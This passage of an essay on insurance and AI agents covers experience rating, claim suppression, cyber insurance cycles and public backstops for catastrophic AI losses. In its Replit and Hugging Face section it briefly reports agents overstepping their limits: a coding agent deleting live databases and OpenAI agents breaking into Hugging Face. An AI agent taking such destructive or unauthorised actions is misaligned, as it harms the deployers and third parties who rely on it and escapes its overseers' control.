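Later research looks more closely at experience rating, which bases a customer's premium on its own past claims. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, found moderate evidence that it reduces injuries. Six studies examined the introduction of experience rating, and seven examined what happens when premiums depend more heavily on past claims.

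*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (2023), by Zhang, Li and colleagues at California's rating bureau, provides more detail for that state. The bureau publishes a score for each employer large enough to qualify. A score of 100 percent means the employer's claims are average for its size and industry. A higher score usually raises the premium and a lower one reduces it.

Employers that received their first score had a 17 percent larger fall in claims in the first year than similar employers without a score. The study also followed employers whose score rose from below 100 percent to above it. By the third year, their claims had fallen by 8 percent more than those of other rated employers, and by 15 percent more in construction.

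An employer that has an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year, whatever its insurer does. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring the change from a year that did not count toward the new score. However, they tested only events they expected to make employers safer, so they did not test whether employers relax after their scores improve. A full assessment of experience rating would need to include that.

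Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, would work poorly for many deployers of AI agents. Over three years, the accounting firm would have a 94 percent chance of no large claims without approvals and a 99 percent chance with them. An insurer that looked only at past claims could hardly tell whether the firm used approvals. It would have to base the premium directly on whether the firm used them, as tank insurers charged more for single-walled tanks.

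### Claims that employers suppress

Raising premiums after a claim rewards employers for preventing injuries, but also for stopping injured workers from claiming. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, studied 21,558 firms in Ontario, where premiums came to depend much more on past claims in 2004. Claim rates fell afterward, in line with a longer trend. But the pattern varied by claim type and period, and the researchers concluded that firms may have been managing claims and costs.

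The best direct evidence of suppression comes from British Columbia, where the Institute for Work & Health (2021) surveyed 699 people who reported a work-related injury or illness. Between 3.7 and 13 percent described pressure from an employer not to report or claim, and the institute considers the lower end more likely. Among workers who had lost at least two days of work, 54 percent did not claim wage benefits. Most had reasons other than employer pressure, such as not knowing they were entitled to benefits or thinking a claim was not worth the trouble.

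Bonuses for accident-free workplaces may make suppression worse. Among workers who described suppression, 41 percent said their employer offered such bonuses, compared with 6 percent of other workers. These figures are rough because the survey relied on people's memories and deliberately included more of the workers most at risk. A bonus shared by a team also gives colleagues a reason to discourage claims.

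Claim suppression is illegal in British Columbia, but the ban seems to have had little effect. A former vice-chair of the province's workers' compensation appeal tribunal found that enforcement was "virtually non-existent" (MacLeod, 2025, *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report*).

Even a little suppression could distort a study that counts claims. Suppose 50 of every 100 injured workers would normally file a claim, and employers pressure four of those 50 into not filing. Claims would fall by 8 percent with no change in injuries, which matches the third-year effect in California. There is no evidence that this happened there, but claims data alone cannot rule it out. The Institute for Work & Health's *What is the extent and nature of claim suppression in British Columbia?* adds that suppression corrupts the data insurers use to set their rates.

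A deployer could hide an agent's error much more easily than a gas station could hide a leak. An airline whose premium rose after each claim might quietly repay the customers who complained, blame an employee in its records, and leave the other affected customers with their losses. Quick repayment is good for the customers who get it, but the insurer would never learn what the agent had done. Basing premiums on the agent's permissions and approvals instead of on claims avoids some of this problem.

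### Anesthesia in the 1980s

Supporters of insurance often cite anesthesia because both injuries and premiums fell. In the early 1980s anesthesiologists were among the more expensive doctors to insure, and many of the worst claims involved patients who had stopped getting enough oxygen before anyone noticed. In July 1985 the nine hospitals of Harvard's anesthesia department adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients. These included having a member of the anesthesia team stay in the room throughout and continually check breathing and circulation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in October 1986.

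Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, counted serious accidents among about a million relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. Ten occurred among 757,000 patients before the monitoring standards and one among 244,000 afterward. The rate fell by about two-thirds, but 11 accidents are too few to prove much. If the standards had made no difference, chance would have produced a result at least this good about one time in five.

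Insurers' files helped doctors learn what was going wrong. In the mid-1980s the society began collecting details from malpractice claims that insurers had finished handling. Tinker and colleagues (1989), in *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps*, had anesthesiologists review more than 1,000 of these claims. The reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented just under a third of the injuries. Most of the benefit would have come from two devices, one measuring oxygen in the blood and the other carbon dioxide in the breath.

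*Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney et al., 2006), a much larger study of the same files, examined 6,894 claims from 1975 to 2000. The share that involved death or permanent brain damage fell steadily over the whole period. It did not fall faster in the late 1980s, even though use of the two devices rose from 6 percent of cases in 1985 to 70 percent in 1989. This suggests that training, drugs and other improvements mattered too. It doesn't prove that the devices were useless, because a share of claims is different from a rate per operation.

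Insurers played a limited part in this. They supplied the claim files, and some offered discounts to doctors who used the new monitors. Anesthesiologists wrote the standards, analyzed the claims and persuaded their colleagues to change. Inflation-adjusted premiums fell over the next two decades, but mostly because losses became fewer and smaller, so the drop is not evidence that prices made doctors careful.

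AI insurers could supply similar files, but someone with enough authority to influence others would have to study them. Anesthesiologists had a professional society whose members all did the same job, while the firms that deploy AI agents range from airlines to accountants and have no such society.

### How AI agents compare

The evidence that insurance reduced harm is strongest where insurers could see whether customers took a precaution and charge less to those who did. Frequent claims, compulsory cover and slow-changing technology probably helped too. The table compares these conditions with today's market for AI agents.

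| Condition | Example from older risks | AI agents today | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers can observe precautions | A tank's age and walls | Partly met | Logs and settings show approvals and payment caps, but only if the customer shares them. They may not show whether a reviewer read a request. |
| Claims are frequent | More than 1,600 leaks a year in Michigan before 1995 | Unmet | Insurers have published almost nothing about paid claims, and many people with small losses never claim. |
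| Prices vary with behavior | A tenfold range in tank premiums | Partly met | Some sellers say that safer systems pay less, but none has published a discount for human approval. |
| Cover is compulsory | Fuel tanks and, in most states, cars | Unmet | Firms have no general legal duty to insure their agents, although some customers require it of vendors. |
| Technology changes slowly | Steel tanks that corrode over decades | Unmet | Models and tools change every few months. |

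These conditions come from a few cases, and nobody has shown that each one is necessary. The evidence is strongest for the condition that prices vary with behavior. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all had compulsory cover, similar tanks and many leaks, and the main change in Michigan was how owners paid for cover.

The evidence on compulsory insurance is mixed. In Michigan, it stopped owners of the worst fuel tanks from avoiding high premiums by going uninsured. Car insurers could not observe how people drove, and compulsory car insurance may have increased deaths. Many insurers still set premiums by revenue and industry, so a law requiring every deployer to insure its AI agents now would resemble the car insurance laws more than Michigan's reform.

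Slow change may matter less than it seems. Monitoring equipment in operating theatres changed quickly in the 1980s, but a patient who stopped breathing was in the same danger as before, so old claims were still useful. Some precautions for AI agents, such as a cap on refunds, also remain useful when the model changes.

An airline's refund agent has a narrow job, which makes it suitable for a performance guarantee. For the same reason, it is a fairly good candidate for the kind of pricing that worked in Michigan.

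## How insurers respond to visible failures and how long it lasts

Michigan changed how gas stations paid for insurance because its state fund had run out of money. Private insurers also tend to change their terms after heavy losses, so a visible AI failure could lead them to ask harder questions about what agents are allowed to do. The longest record of whether such changes last comes from cyber insurance, where prices rose sharply after 2020 and then fell for three years.

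### From an incident to a renewal

Suppose an airline's AI agent refunds $400,000 to the wrong people in March. The airline reports the loss in April, and its insurer spends several months working out what happened and how much it owes. When the policy comes up for renewal in January, the insurer might raise the premium or ask whether an employee approves large refunds. The airline can then add approvals, pay the higher premium or find another insurer.

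Other airlines learn more slowly. If the insurer adds the question to its application form in October and its policies renew evenly through the year, half of its customers won't see the question until April or later.

Many losses never prompt a response from insurers. An airline with a $25,000 retention has no reason to claim for a $20,000 mistake, and it might settle a larger one privately to avoid a higher premium. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) cites an estimate that insurance covers only about 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Companies also underreport incidents because they fear reputational or legal consequences. Near-misses can easily go unrecorded too, although a mistaken refund that an employee catches in time is as informative as one that goes through.

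An insurer can also draw the wrong lesson from a claim. If the claims file lists the loss as a payment error without mentioning that an agent made the payment, the insurer may never connect it with similar losses elsewhere.

Insurers sometimes react before they have any claims. Dyson (2026) reports that the launch of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities, made cyber insurers wary even though they had seen few mass attacks of the kind they feared. Tom Draper of the cyber insurer Coalition said insurers should scan for the same weaknesses attackers would look for. News of a serious agent failure could likewise be enough for an underwriter to add a question to an insurance form. But San Jose (2026) warns in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* that forms have fallen behind the methods ransomware gangs use to get in.

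### The underwriting cycle

Competition limits what even a well-informed insurer can charge. Insurance prices tend to move in a cycle. Losses push prices up, higher prices bring profits that attract new insurers, and competition pushes prices down again. Insurers call a period of high prices and strict terms a hard market, and a period of low prices and loose terms a soft market.

The table follows one typical customer through an invented cycle in cyber insurance. Expenses are 30 percent of the premium throughout.

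| Stage | Premium | Expected claims | Expenses | Insurer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | $10,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Attacks increase | $10,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Insurers raise prices | $15,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| Customers add safeguards | $15,000 | $6,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| New insurers compete | $10,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
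| Competition goes too far | $8,000 | $6,000 | $2,400 | −$400 |

Competition can push prices too low because an insurer sets its price before it knows what the claims will cost. A new insurer that charges $8,000 may take a year or two to discover that it is losing money.

In this example, the premium falls from $15,000 to $10,000 because the safeguards worked, so a lower price does not show that everyone has forgotten the attacks. The $10,000 premium is right as long as customers keep their safeguards. If they drop them because the premium no longer seems worth worrying about, expected claims return to $9,000 and the cycle starts again.

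### Ransomware and the hard market

Claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays the attacker, rose during the Covid-19 pandemic, and insurers raised prices sharply in 2020 and 2021. The increases slowed in 2022 and early 2023, according to S&P Global (2025). Businesses worldwide spent $15.3 billion on cyber insurance in 2024, twice as much as in 2020, though some of that growth came from new customers.

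Currat and colleagues report that many insurers also lowered the limits on what they would pay for ransomware losses and demanded stronger security. The usual requirements included multi-factor authentication, software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder, and a network divided into sections so that an intruder can't reach all of it. Insurers also came to treat reliable backups as a minimum requirement, since a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay a ransom.

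*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) found that early cyber insurers already unanimously refused to pay for losses caused by a failure to back up files. That rule seems not to have worked well, since insurers still had to tighten their requirements fourteen years later. A likely explanation is that they did not check customers' answers until the ransomware wave, as Joerg Proeve noted. A requirement can therefore stay in a policy for years without changing what customers do, and the same could happen to a clause that requires approval for an agent's payments.

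High prices can also drive customers away. *Financial firms rethink after cyber insurance premium spike* reports that some financial firms considered buying less cover and spending more on security instead. Firms that did so may have become safer, but their insurers would have had less influence over them.

### What the safeguards did to losses

The number of claims has since stabilized or fallen in parts of the main cyber insurance markets. Currat and colleagues attribute this mainly to better security at insured firms. Coalition's figures are consistent with that view. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) reports that the overall frequency of Coalition's cyber claims stayed roughly stable from 2022 through 2025.

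It is harder to tell how much insurers contributed to the improvement. Their customers had other reasons to improve security, including the fear of being the next company in the news. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* lists stricter security requirements among the reasons cyber insurance has stayed profitable, but it also describes insurers withdrawing from parts of the market that lost money. Dropping the worst customers reduces an insurer's claims even if nobody's security improves.

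Evidence on ransom payments is mixed too. Coalition found that a record 86 percent of affected businesses refused to pay in 2025, as one would expect if more of them had working backups. But Currat and colleagues also cite research by Semperis, a security company, in which payment rates were rising. They mention studies that found cyber insurance improved customers' security practices, though better practices alone don't show how much money the requirements saved.

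Losses can rise even when claims become less frequent. In 2025, claim frequency among large American businesses fell by 34 percent, but the average claim more than doubled, to over $4.4 million, according to Chubb figures in Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026). Claims therefore cost at least 32 percent more per customer than a year earlier (0.66 × 2 = 1.32). Multi-factor authentication can keep an attacker out, but it does little to reduce the cost of a long shutdown or a privacy lawsuit once an attacker gets in.

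An insurer of AI agents could run into the same problem if it required more testing but no cap on payments.

### Three years of falling prices

Cyber insurance prices have fallen every quarter since the third quarter of 2023, according to an index kept by the broker Marsh. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports a 4 percent fall in the third quarter of 2026. Prices fell about 13 percent in 2025 and about another 5 percent in the first part of 2026, for a total of about 17 percent. In Britain, companies with revenue between £1 billion and £5 billion got average cuts of 19 percent. Even so, a Marsh broker told Dyson that prices were still above their level before 2019.

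Attacks continued during this period. In 2025 an attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, leaving many of its small suppliers without a buyer. Insurance prices kept falling, partly because some victims of that year's big attacks had little or no insurance. A broker told S&P Global that he had not seen any insurer withdraw from the affected industries, such as British retail, manufacturing and airlines.

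Insurers responded to the Jaguar Land Rover attack by selling more cover. According to an executive at the insurer Markel, they created products that pay small suppliers for lost profits when an attack shuts down a large customer. So a visible failure doesn't always make insurers stricter. In a soft market, an insurer may see a frightening story about an AI agent mainly as a reason for firms to buy a policy.

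Security requirements seem to have held up better than prices. S&P Global Ratings says insurers kept enforcing them while competition drove prices down and led some insurers to broaden their cover. *Beazley leaning on data-driven underwriting in soft market* (Luckham, 2026) reports that Beazley, a large cyber insurer, relied more on data when assessing smaller firms to keep its underwriting disciplined. CIO Dive found that insurers were also examining claims more closely as prices fell, which makes it harder for customers to collect on their policies.

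This is the best evidence so far that insurers can keep a safeguard in place through a soft market. But it rests largely on general assessments of the industry. A count of how many policies required multi-factor authentication in 2021 and in 2026 would be much stronger evidence.

### Why approvals may be harder to keep

Multi-factor authentication costs little once a company has set it up, and removing it would take some effort. But human approval of an agent's actions costs wages every year, so a manager always has a reason to reconsider it.

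A soft market could affect this decision. Suppose the accounting firm from earlier sections has an insurer that gives a 40 percent discount to firms that approve deletions.

| | Before prices fall | After a 17 percent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Premium without approvals | $12,500 | $10,331 |
| Discount for approvals | $5,000 | $4,132 |
| Saving in expected retentions | $450 | $450 |
| Total saving from approvals | $5,450 | $4,582 |
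| Cost of approvals | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Does the firm keep approvals? | Yes | No |

The agent is as dangerous as before, and the insurer still offers the same percentage discount for approvals. The firm drops approvals only because the premium has fallen, so the discount saves it less money, while wages have not fallen. An insurer could prevent this by making approvals a condition of cover, but the firm could then switch to another insurer that doesn't require them.

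### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks jumped in October 2026. Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of the month, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May (Insurance Journal, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*, 2026). Marsh attributed a significant number of them to attackers who used AI. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 percent. Sygnia, an Israeli security company, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June.

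An incident that a client reports to its broker may never become a paid claim, and comparing two short periods can exaggerate a trend. But email fraud had already been increasing in Coalition's claims. Woods reports that claims involving attackers who got into a company's email rose by 30 percent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026, and there is growing evidence that AI contributed.

Marsh's latest price figures cover July to September, so they can't show how insurers responded to what happened in October. The American market was already turning in those months, with cyber prices flat after a run of declines and underwriters paying closer attention to cyber risks linked to AI. In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) had pointed to rising loss ratios as a sign that American prices were close to their floor.

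S&P Global Ratings said the soft market could end with insurers raising prices gradually, which it considered more likely, or continuing to undercharge until losses forced a sudden correction like the one in 2021. Its forecast used data from before the October attacks, and a large wave of claims would make a sudden correction more likely. The research firm GlobalData expects total cyber premiums to grow by 10 percent in 2027, but that figure includes premiums from new customers, so it is not a forecast of prices.

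Higher cyber insurance prices probably wouldn't make firms much more careful with their own agents unless insurers tied prices to that care. Most of these losses came from criminals who used AI, and a firm can be a victim even if it has no agents. David Warr, who manages cyber insurance at QBE, told Dyson he would expect insurers to raise prices for the industries that suffer the most attacks. An airline whose staff approve every refund its agent proposes could then face the same increase as one that lets its agent issue refunds without approval.

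Insurers have a stronger reason to ask about agents if attackers can take them over. A cyber insurer worried about AI-assisted attacks could ask what each agent has permission to do, as it already asks about employees' accounts.

Human approval would not stop every loss of this kind. In a claim that Coalition handled in 2026, an employee joined a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive, checked the payment instructions with a lawyer from a firm that did not exist, and sent $190,000 to criminals. An insurer that learned from this claim would ask how employees check payments, as well as whether a person approves them.

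### Replit and Hugging Face

In a well-known failure in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

It is unclear whether anyone made an insurance claim over the deletion, and there may have been little to claim for, since the data was recovered. The case shows that a well-known failure can add little to insurers' records. It also shows that bad publicity can lead a vendor to add a safeguard within days, long before any policy comes up for renewal.

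Despite the publicity, a similar failure happened nine months later, when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases. One repeat can't show how many firms had restricted their agents in the meantime, but at least one agent still had enough access to do the same kind of damage. An insurer that covered both companies could have asked PocketOS about the first company's mistake.

In the other, more serious failure, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

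This case could lead to insurance claims in several ways. Hugging Face might claim its own costs under a cyber policy. OpenAI might claim the cost of defending the lawsuit under a liability policy, although cover for fines and penalties depends on what the law allows. But if OpenAI paid from its own funds, no outside insurer would have a claim to learn from. It is not publicly known whether either company has made a claim.

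If the lawsuit goes ahead, any insurer may still be able to learn from the documents and testimony which safeguards were missing. That could take years, whereas an underwriter could ask OpenAI's business customers about their own agents at the next renewal.

Insurers have changed their policies since both incidents, but the changes are hard to attribute to either one. The Insurance Services Office published its AI exclusions in the same month as the Replit deletion, so it must have started writing them earlier. Cowbell added AI factors to its rating system in the month of the Hugging Face break-in, probably too soon to be a response to it. In September 2026 Beazley added wording to its cyber policy to clarify how it treats AI-related attacks. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) links this change to such attacks in general.

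*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) likewise attributes insurers' interest in exclusions to nervousness about AI as a whole. Phillips reports that more than 60 groups of insurers have filed to adopt the exclusions, though not all have used them. This matters for autonomy because a general fear of AI tends to produce general exclusions. An insurer that had studied the Replit deletion closely could respond more specifically, such as by refusing to cover agents that can delete a live database without approval.

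If an insurer changed its practices because of one of these incidents, the change would be easy to recognize. The insurer might ask applicants whether any agent can delete both a database and its backups, or it might add a surcharge for agents with that permission and cite the losses that justified it in a rate filing. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, an insurer might ask AI developers how they contain agents during testing.

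### Changes that outlast high prices

The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack led to a lasting change in the wording of insurance policies, but not in safeguards. The malware caused damage around the world, and companies claimed about 85 percent of the insured losses under property policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded cyber losses, known as "silent cover". In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state clearly in every policy whether it covered cyber losses.

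The rule seems to have worked. Currat and colleagues report that in a British stress test in 2022, silent cover accounted for about 7 percent of insurers' losses in each scenario, much less than in a similar test in 2019. In 2024, Lloyd's issued further guidance on excluding attacks backed by governments, even though prices were falling by then. Half of the insurance groups in Bermuda still had some silent cover.

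Lloyd's rule against vague policy wording probably lasted because it applied to every insurer in that market, so none could win customers from another by ignoring it. An insurer that requires approvals for AI agents can lose customers to competitors that don't, because no similar rule binds them all.

Reinsurers could provide some of that protection. Cyber insurers pass a large share of their risk to reinsurers, and S&P Global Ratings expects reinsurers to be central to keeping the market disciplined. If the main reinsurers refused to back policies for agents that can make large payments without approval, an insurer that dropped the approval requirement would have to keep more of the risk itself. But reinsurers also compete with each other and had ample capital in 2026, which makes it harder for any of them to insist on the requirement.

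If insurers kept their conditions for AI agents through a soft market, when premiums fall, and kept checking that firms met them, that would show that insurance had a lasting effect on how firms use agents. A researcher could test this by collecting the same insurers' application forms and policies every year and recording what they require of agents and how often the insurers ask to see the logs. The results from years when premiums fell would be the most useful.

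Firms would also have to keep their safeguards after their premiums fell. Suppose insurers raise prices after a bad year, and 100 firms respond by requiring approval for their agents' large payments. Three years later, when prices have returned to their old level, researchers could check the agents' logs to see how many of those firms still require it. The price rise may have changed the firms' habits if 80 still do, but if only 20 do, it made most of them more cautious for only a few years.

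The researchers would need to account for improvements in the agents. A firm might sensibly drop approvals because its new agent rarely makes mistakes, not because it has forgotten past failures. To check for this, the researchers could have someone review a sample of each agent's payments. It would be worrying if a firm dropped approvals while its agent was still making expensive mistakes.

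## Rare, severe losses and the case for public insurance

Even an insurer that kept its conditions in place through every soft market would charge only for the losses it might have to pay, and an AI agent's worst mistake could cost far more than any policy limit. Some researchers argue that governments have to deal with losses above the limit, either by insuring them or by making firms pay for them in some other way.

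### Harm that a firm could never pay for

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to send updates to hospitals' computer systems. Each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that a bad update causes $1 billion in harm. The company has $50 million in assets and a liability policy with a $10 million limit and no retention.

Engineers could test and approve every update for $200,000 a year, which would halve the chance of the accident.

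| Who bears the loss | Share of a $1 billion accident | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving from approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $10 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Company | $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Hospitals, patients and others | $940 million | $940,000 | $470,000 |
| Total | $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

The approvals are worth $500,000 a year to society, but they save the company and its insurer only $30,000 combined. The company will therefore let its agent send updates without approval. Better information would not help, because even an insurer that read every log would expect to save only $5,000 and could not justify a much larger discount.

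A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, extended his earlier model of care to such firms. In that model, an uninsured firm that can afford the whole loss L minimizes x + p(x)L, its spending on care plus its expected loss. A firm with assets y, smaller than L, can never pay more than y. If it doesn't mind risk, it minimizes

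x + p(x)y

A firm can lose no more than its assets, so one with $100 million or less would spend the same on care whether an accident cost $100 million or $100 billion. Shavell adds that such a firm may take on activities it should avoid altogether. His example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Whether an uninsured firm gains from taking precautions also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and the software company would need more than $400 million in assets before the approvals saved it more than they cost. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing. Approvals would then remove the company's whole expected payment instead of half of it, so $200 million in assets would be enough, assuming a court would consider it negligent to skip the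 approvals.

The company could in principle buy $1 billion of cover, but it has little reason to. Without insurance it would pay at most $50 million, so 95 percent of the claims its premium covered would be for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell concludes that a firm like this may rationally buy little or no insurance.

### One fault in a thousand firms

Many smaller losses can also overwhelm an insurer if they happen together. An insurer covering 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss, expects $10 million in claims a year. If the losses are independent, about ten firms have a loss in a typical year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500. At a 60 percent target loss ratio, the insurer collects about $16.7 million in premiums and needs only a modest reserve for bad years.

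Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and the losses come from a single fault in it. Expected claims are still $10 million, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody has a loss, and in the other year the losses total $1 billion. Paying for those losses would take 60 years of premiums.

The insurer would need access to about $1 billion to make its promise believable, and investors expect a return for putting money at risk. If they want 5 percent a year more than a safe investment pays, the capital costs $50 million a year, five times the expected claims. Each firm's premium would rise from about $16,700 to at least $60,000.

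Real portfolios fall between these extremes, partly because firms give the same model different permissions. If employees at half of the firms caught the faulty action, the worst year would cost $500 million. Each of those firms would save the insurer $10,000 in expected claims and $50,000 in capital costs. An insurer that accounts for shared faults could therefore justify a much bigger discount for firms that require human approval than one that assesses each customer separately.

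Insurers cannot spread this risk much by covering different customers, because most deployers depend on the same few developers. They may therefore prefer to exclude AI from coverage altogether.

### What a clean record shows

It is tempting to judge the risk of a disaster by how long firms have gone without one. Suppose an insurer has records covering 300 comparable, independent years of agent use, such as 100 firms for three years, with no severe losses. If the true chance were 1 percent a year, the probability of a record this clean would be

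0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 1 in 20. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record can only just rule out risks above 1 percent a year. A convenient approximation is that n years without a loss are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3/n. Ruling out the software company's 0.1 percent risk would take about 3,000 clean years.

Three calendar years of records from 1,000 customers give an insurer 3,000 years of evidence only if the customers' risks are independent. If they all use the same model, a year without severe losses at 1,000 firms provides little more evidence about a fault in that model than a year without them at one firm. A major update to the model also makes records from earlier years less comparable.

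### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts charge firms for the risk of these catastrophes before they happen, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) in smaller cases that a firm can afford.

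Suppose the software company's agent also has a 4 percent yearly chance of a near miss, in which a bad update briefly disrupts one hospital. The company and its insurer escape $940,000 a year in expected liability for the $1 billion accident. To charge the company for it, a court would set punitive damages at

$940,000 / 0.04 = $23.5 million

for each near miss. If approvals halve the chance of near misses as well as of the big accident, they save the company $470,000 a year in expected punitive damages. With the $30,000 from before, that makes $500,000, exactly what they are worth to society.

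This works only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of a near miss were 0.5 percent a year, the court would have to award $188 million, but the company has only $50 million. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when warning shots are unlikely.

A firm might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. The software company could add a check that catches small faults at single hospitals but misses one that affects them all. Its punitive damages would fall while the risk of a $1 billion accident stayed the same. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a real danger and argues that courts should put heavy weight on how closely the risk of a near miss and the risk of the disaster move together. A near miss would then lead to large punitive damages only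 if the steps that prevent it also tend to prevent the disaster.

That is the right principle, but a jury would struggle to apply it. OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face looks like a near miss, yet experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred about what it implies for the chance of something worse. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and inconsistent. He also doubts that such noisy estimates would make developers safer, since they might gain more from investing in a good legal team than in safety work. And he warns that using punitive damages in this way may violate constitutional due process.

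Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose combining punitive damages with strict liability and a requirement to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. The insurance would make more money available to pay damages. The software company could pay the $188 million award if it had $200 million of cover that included punitive damages, although some American states do not allow insurers to cover them.

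### The nuclear model

Supporters of public insurance most often cite nuclear power as a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators owe after an accident and arranges in advance who will pay. The table shows how the Act's layers of payment, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), would apply to an accident that causes $20 billion in harm to the public.

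| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay | Share of a $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Private insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Industry assessments | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million for each | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million | About $750 million |
| Anything above | Congress decides | Not specified | About $3.7 billion |

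Trout and colleagues describe the government as the last layer of this system and want something similar for AI. But the Act does not promise that the government will pay. It requires Congress to consider further compensation and does not specify where the money would come from.

The industry layer gives each owner a stake in the safety of every other plant. After a $2 billion accident, private insurers would pay $500 million and every owner would pay about $15.8 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. The operators also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the institute once shared its ignored warnings with a utility's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to two top executives being fired.

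Private insurers have been willing to cover the first layer at a modest price. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. At a 60 percent target loss ratio, that would pay for one full $500 million claim roughly every 760 years. (The true ratio may differ, and smaller claims would use up some of the money.)

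In the system's one serious test, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has gone beyond the first layer of coverage, so nobody knows how well the later layers would work. Each reactor owner can limit its payments to $24.7 million a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

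Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because operators don't insure against the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that without the Act, victims might wait longer for compensation or get none.

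An AI version would have fewer firms to share the cost. To raise $15 billion from five leading developers, the government would have to charge each $3 billion. Some could afford that, but the developer that caused the accident might be bankrupt by then, and a fault shared by several models could weaken all five at once.

Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and would protect everyone else in the chain from liability. He chooses developers because they can prevent catastrophes at the lowest cost, especially as agents become more autonomous and deployers understand less of what the agents do. He expects that a cap much higher than $200 billion would mostly lead developers to do less, without making them more careful.

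This differs from the nuclear system, where Price-Anderson puts liability on the plant's operator, whose nearest equivalent is the deployer. Under Trout's rule, the software company could give its agents more autonomy by dropping its approvals and owe nothing for the $1 billion accident. The developer would have to prevent that itself, perhaps through contracts that bar agents from updating hospital systems without human approval. It might be able to enforce such terms with a few large customers but probably not with thousands of small ones.

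### The terrorism backstop

Government support helped a new industry start in the nuclear case, while the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back to a risk they had abandoned. Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost, much as some policies now cover AI without mentioning it. After the attacks, which caused about $60 billion in insured losses in today's money, insurers withdrew that coverage.

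The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays part of the claims after a large attack. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack and the industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Each insurer first pays claims up to 20 percent of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

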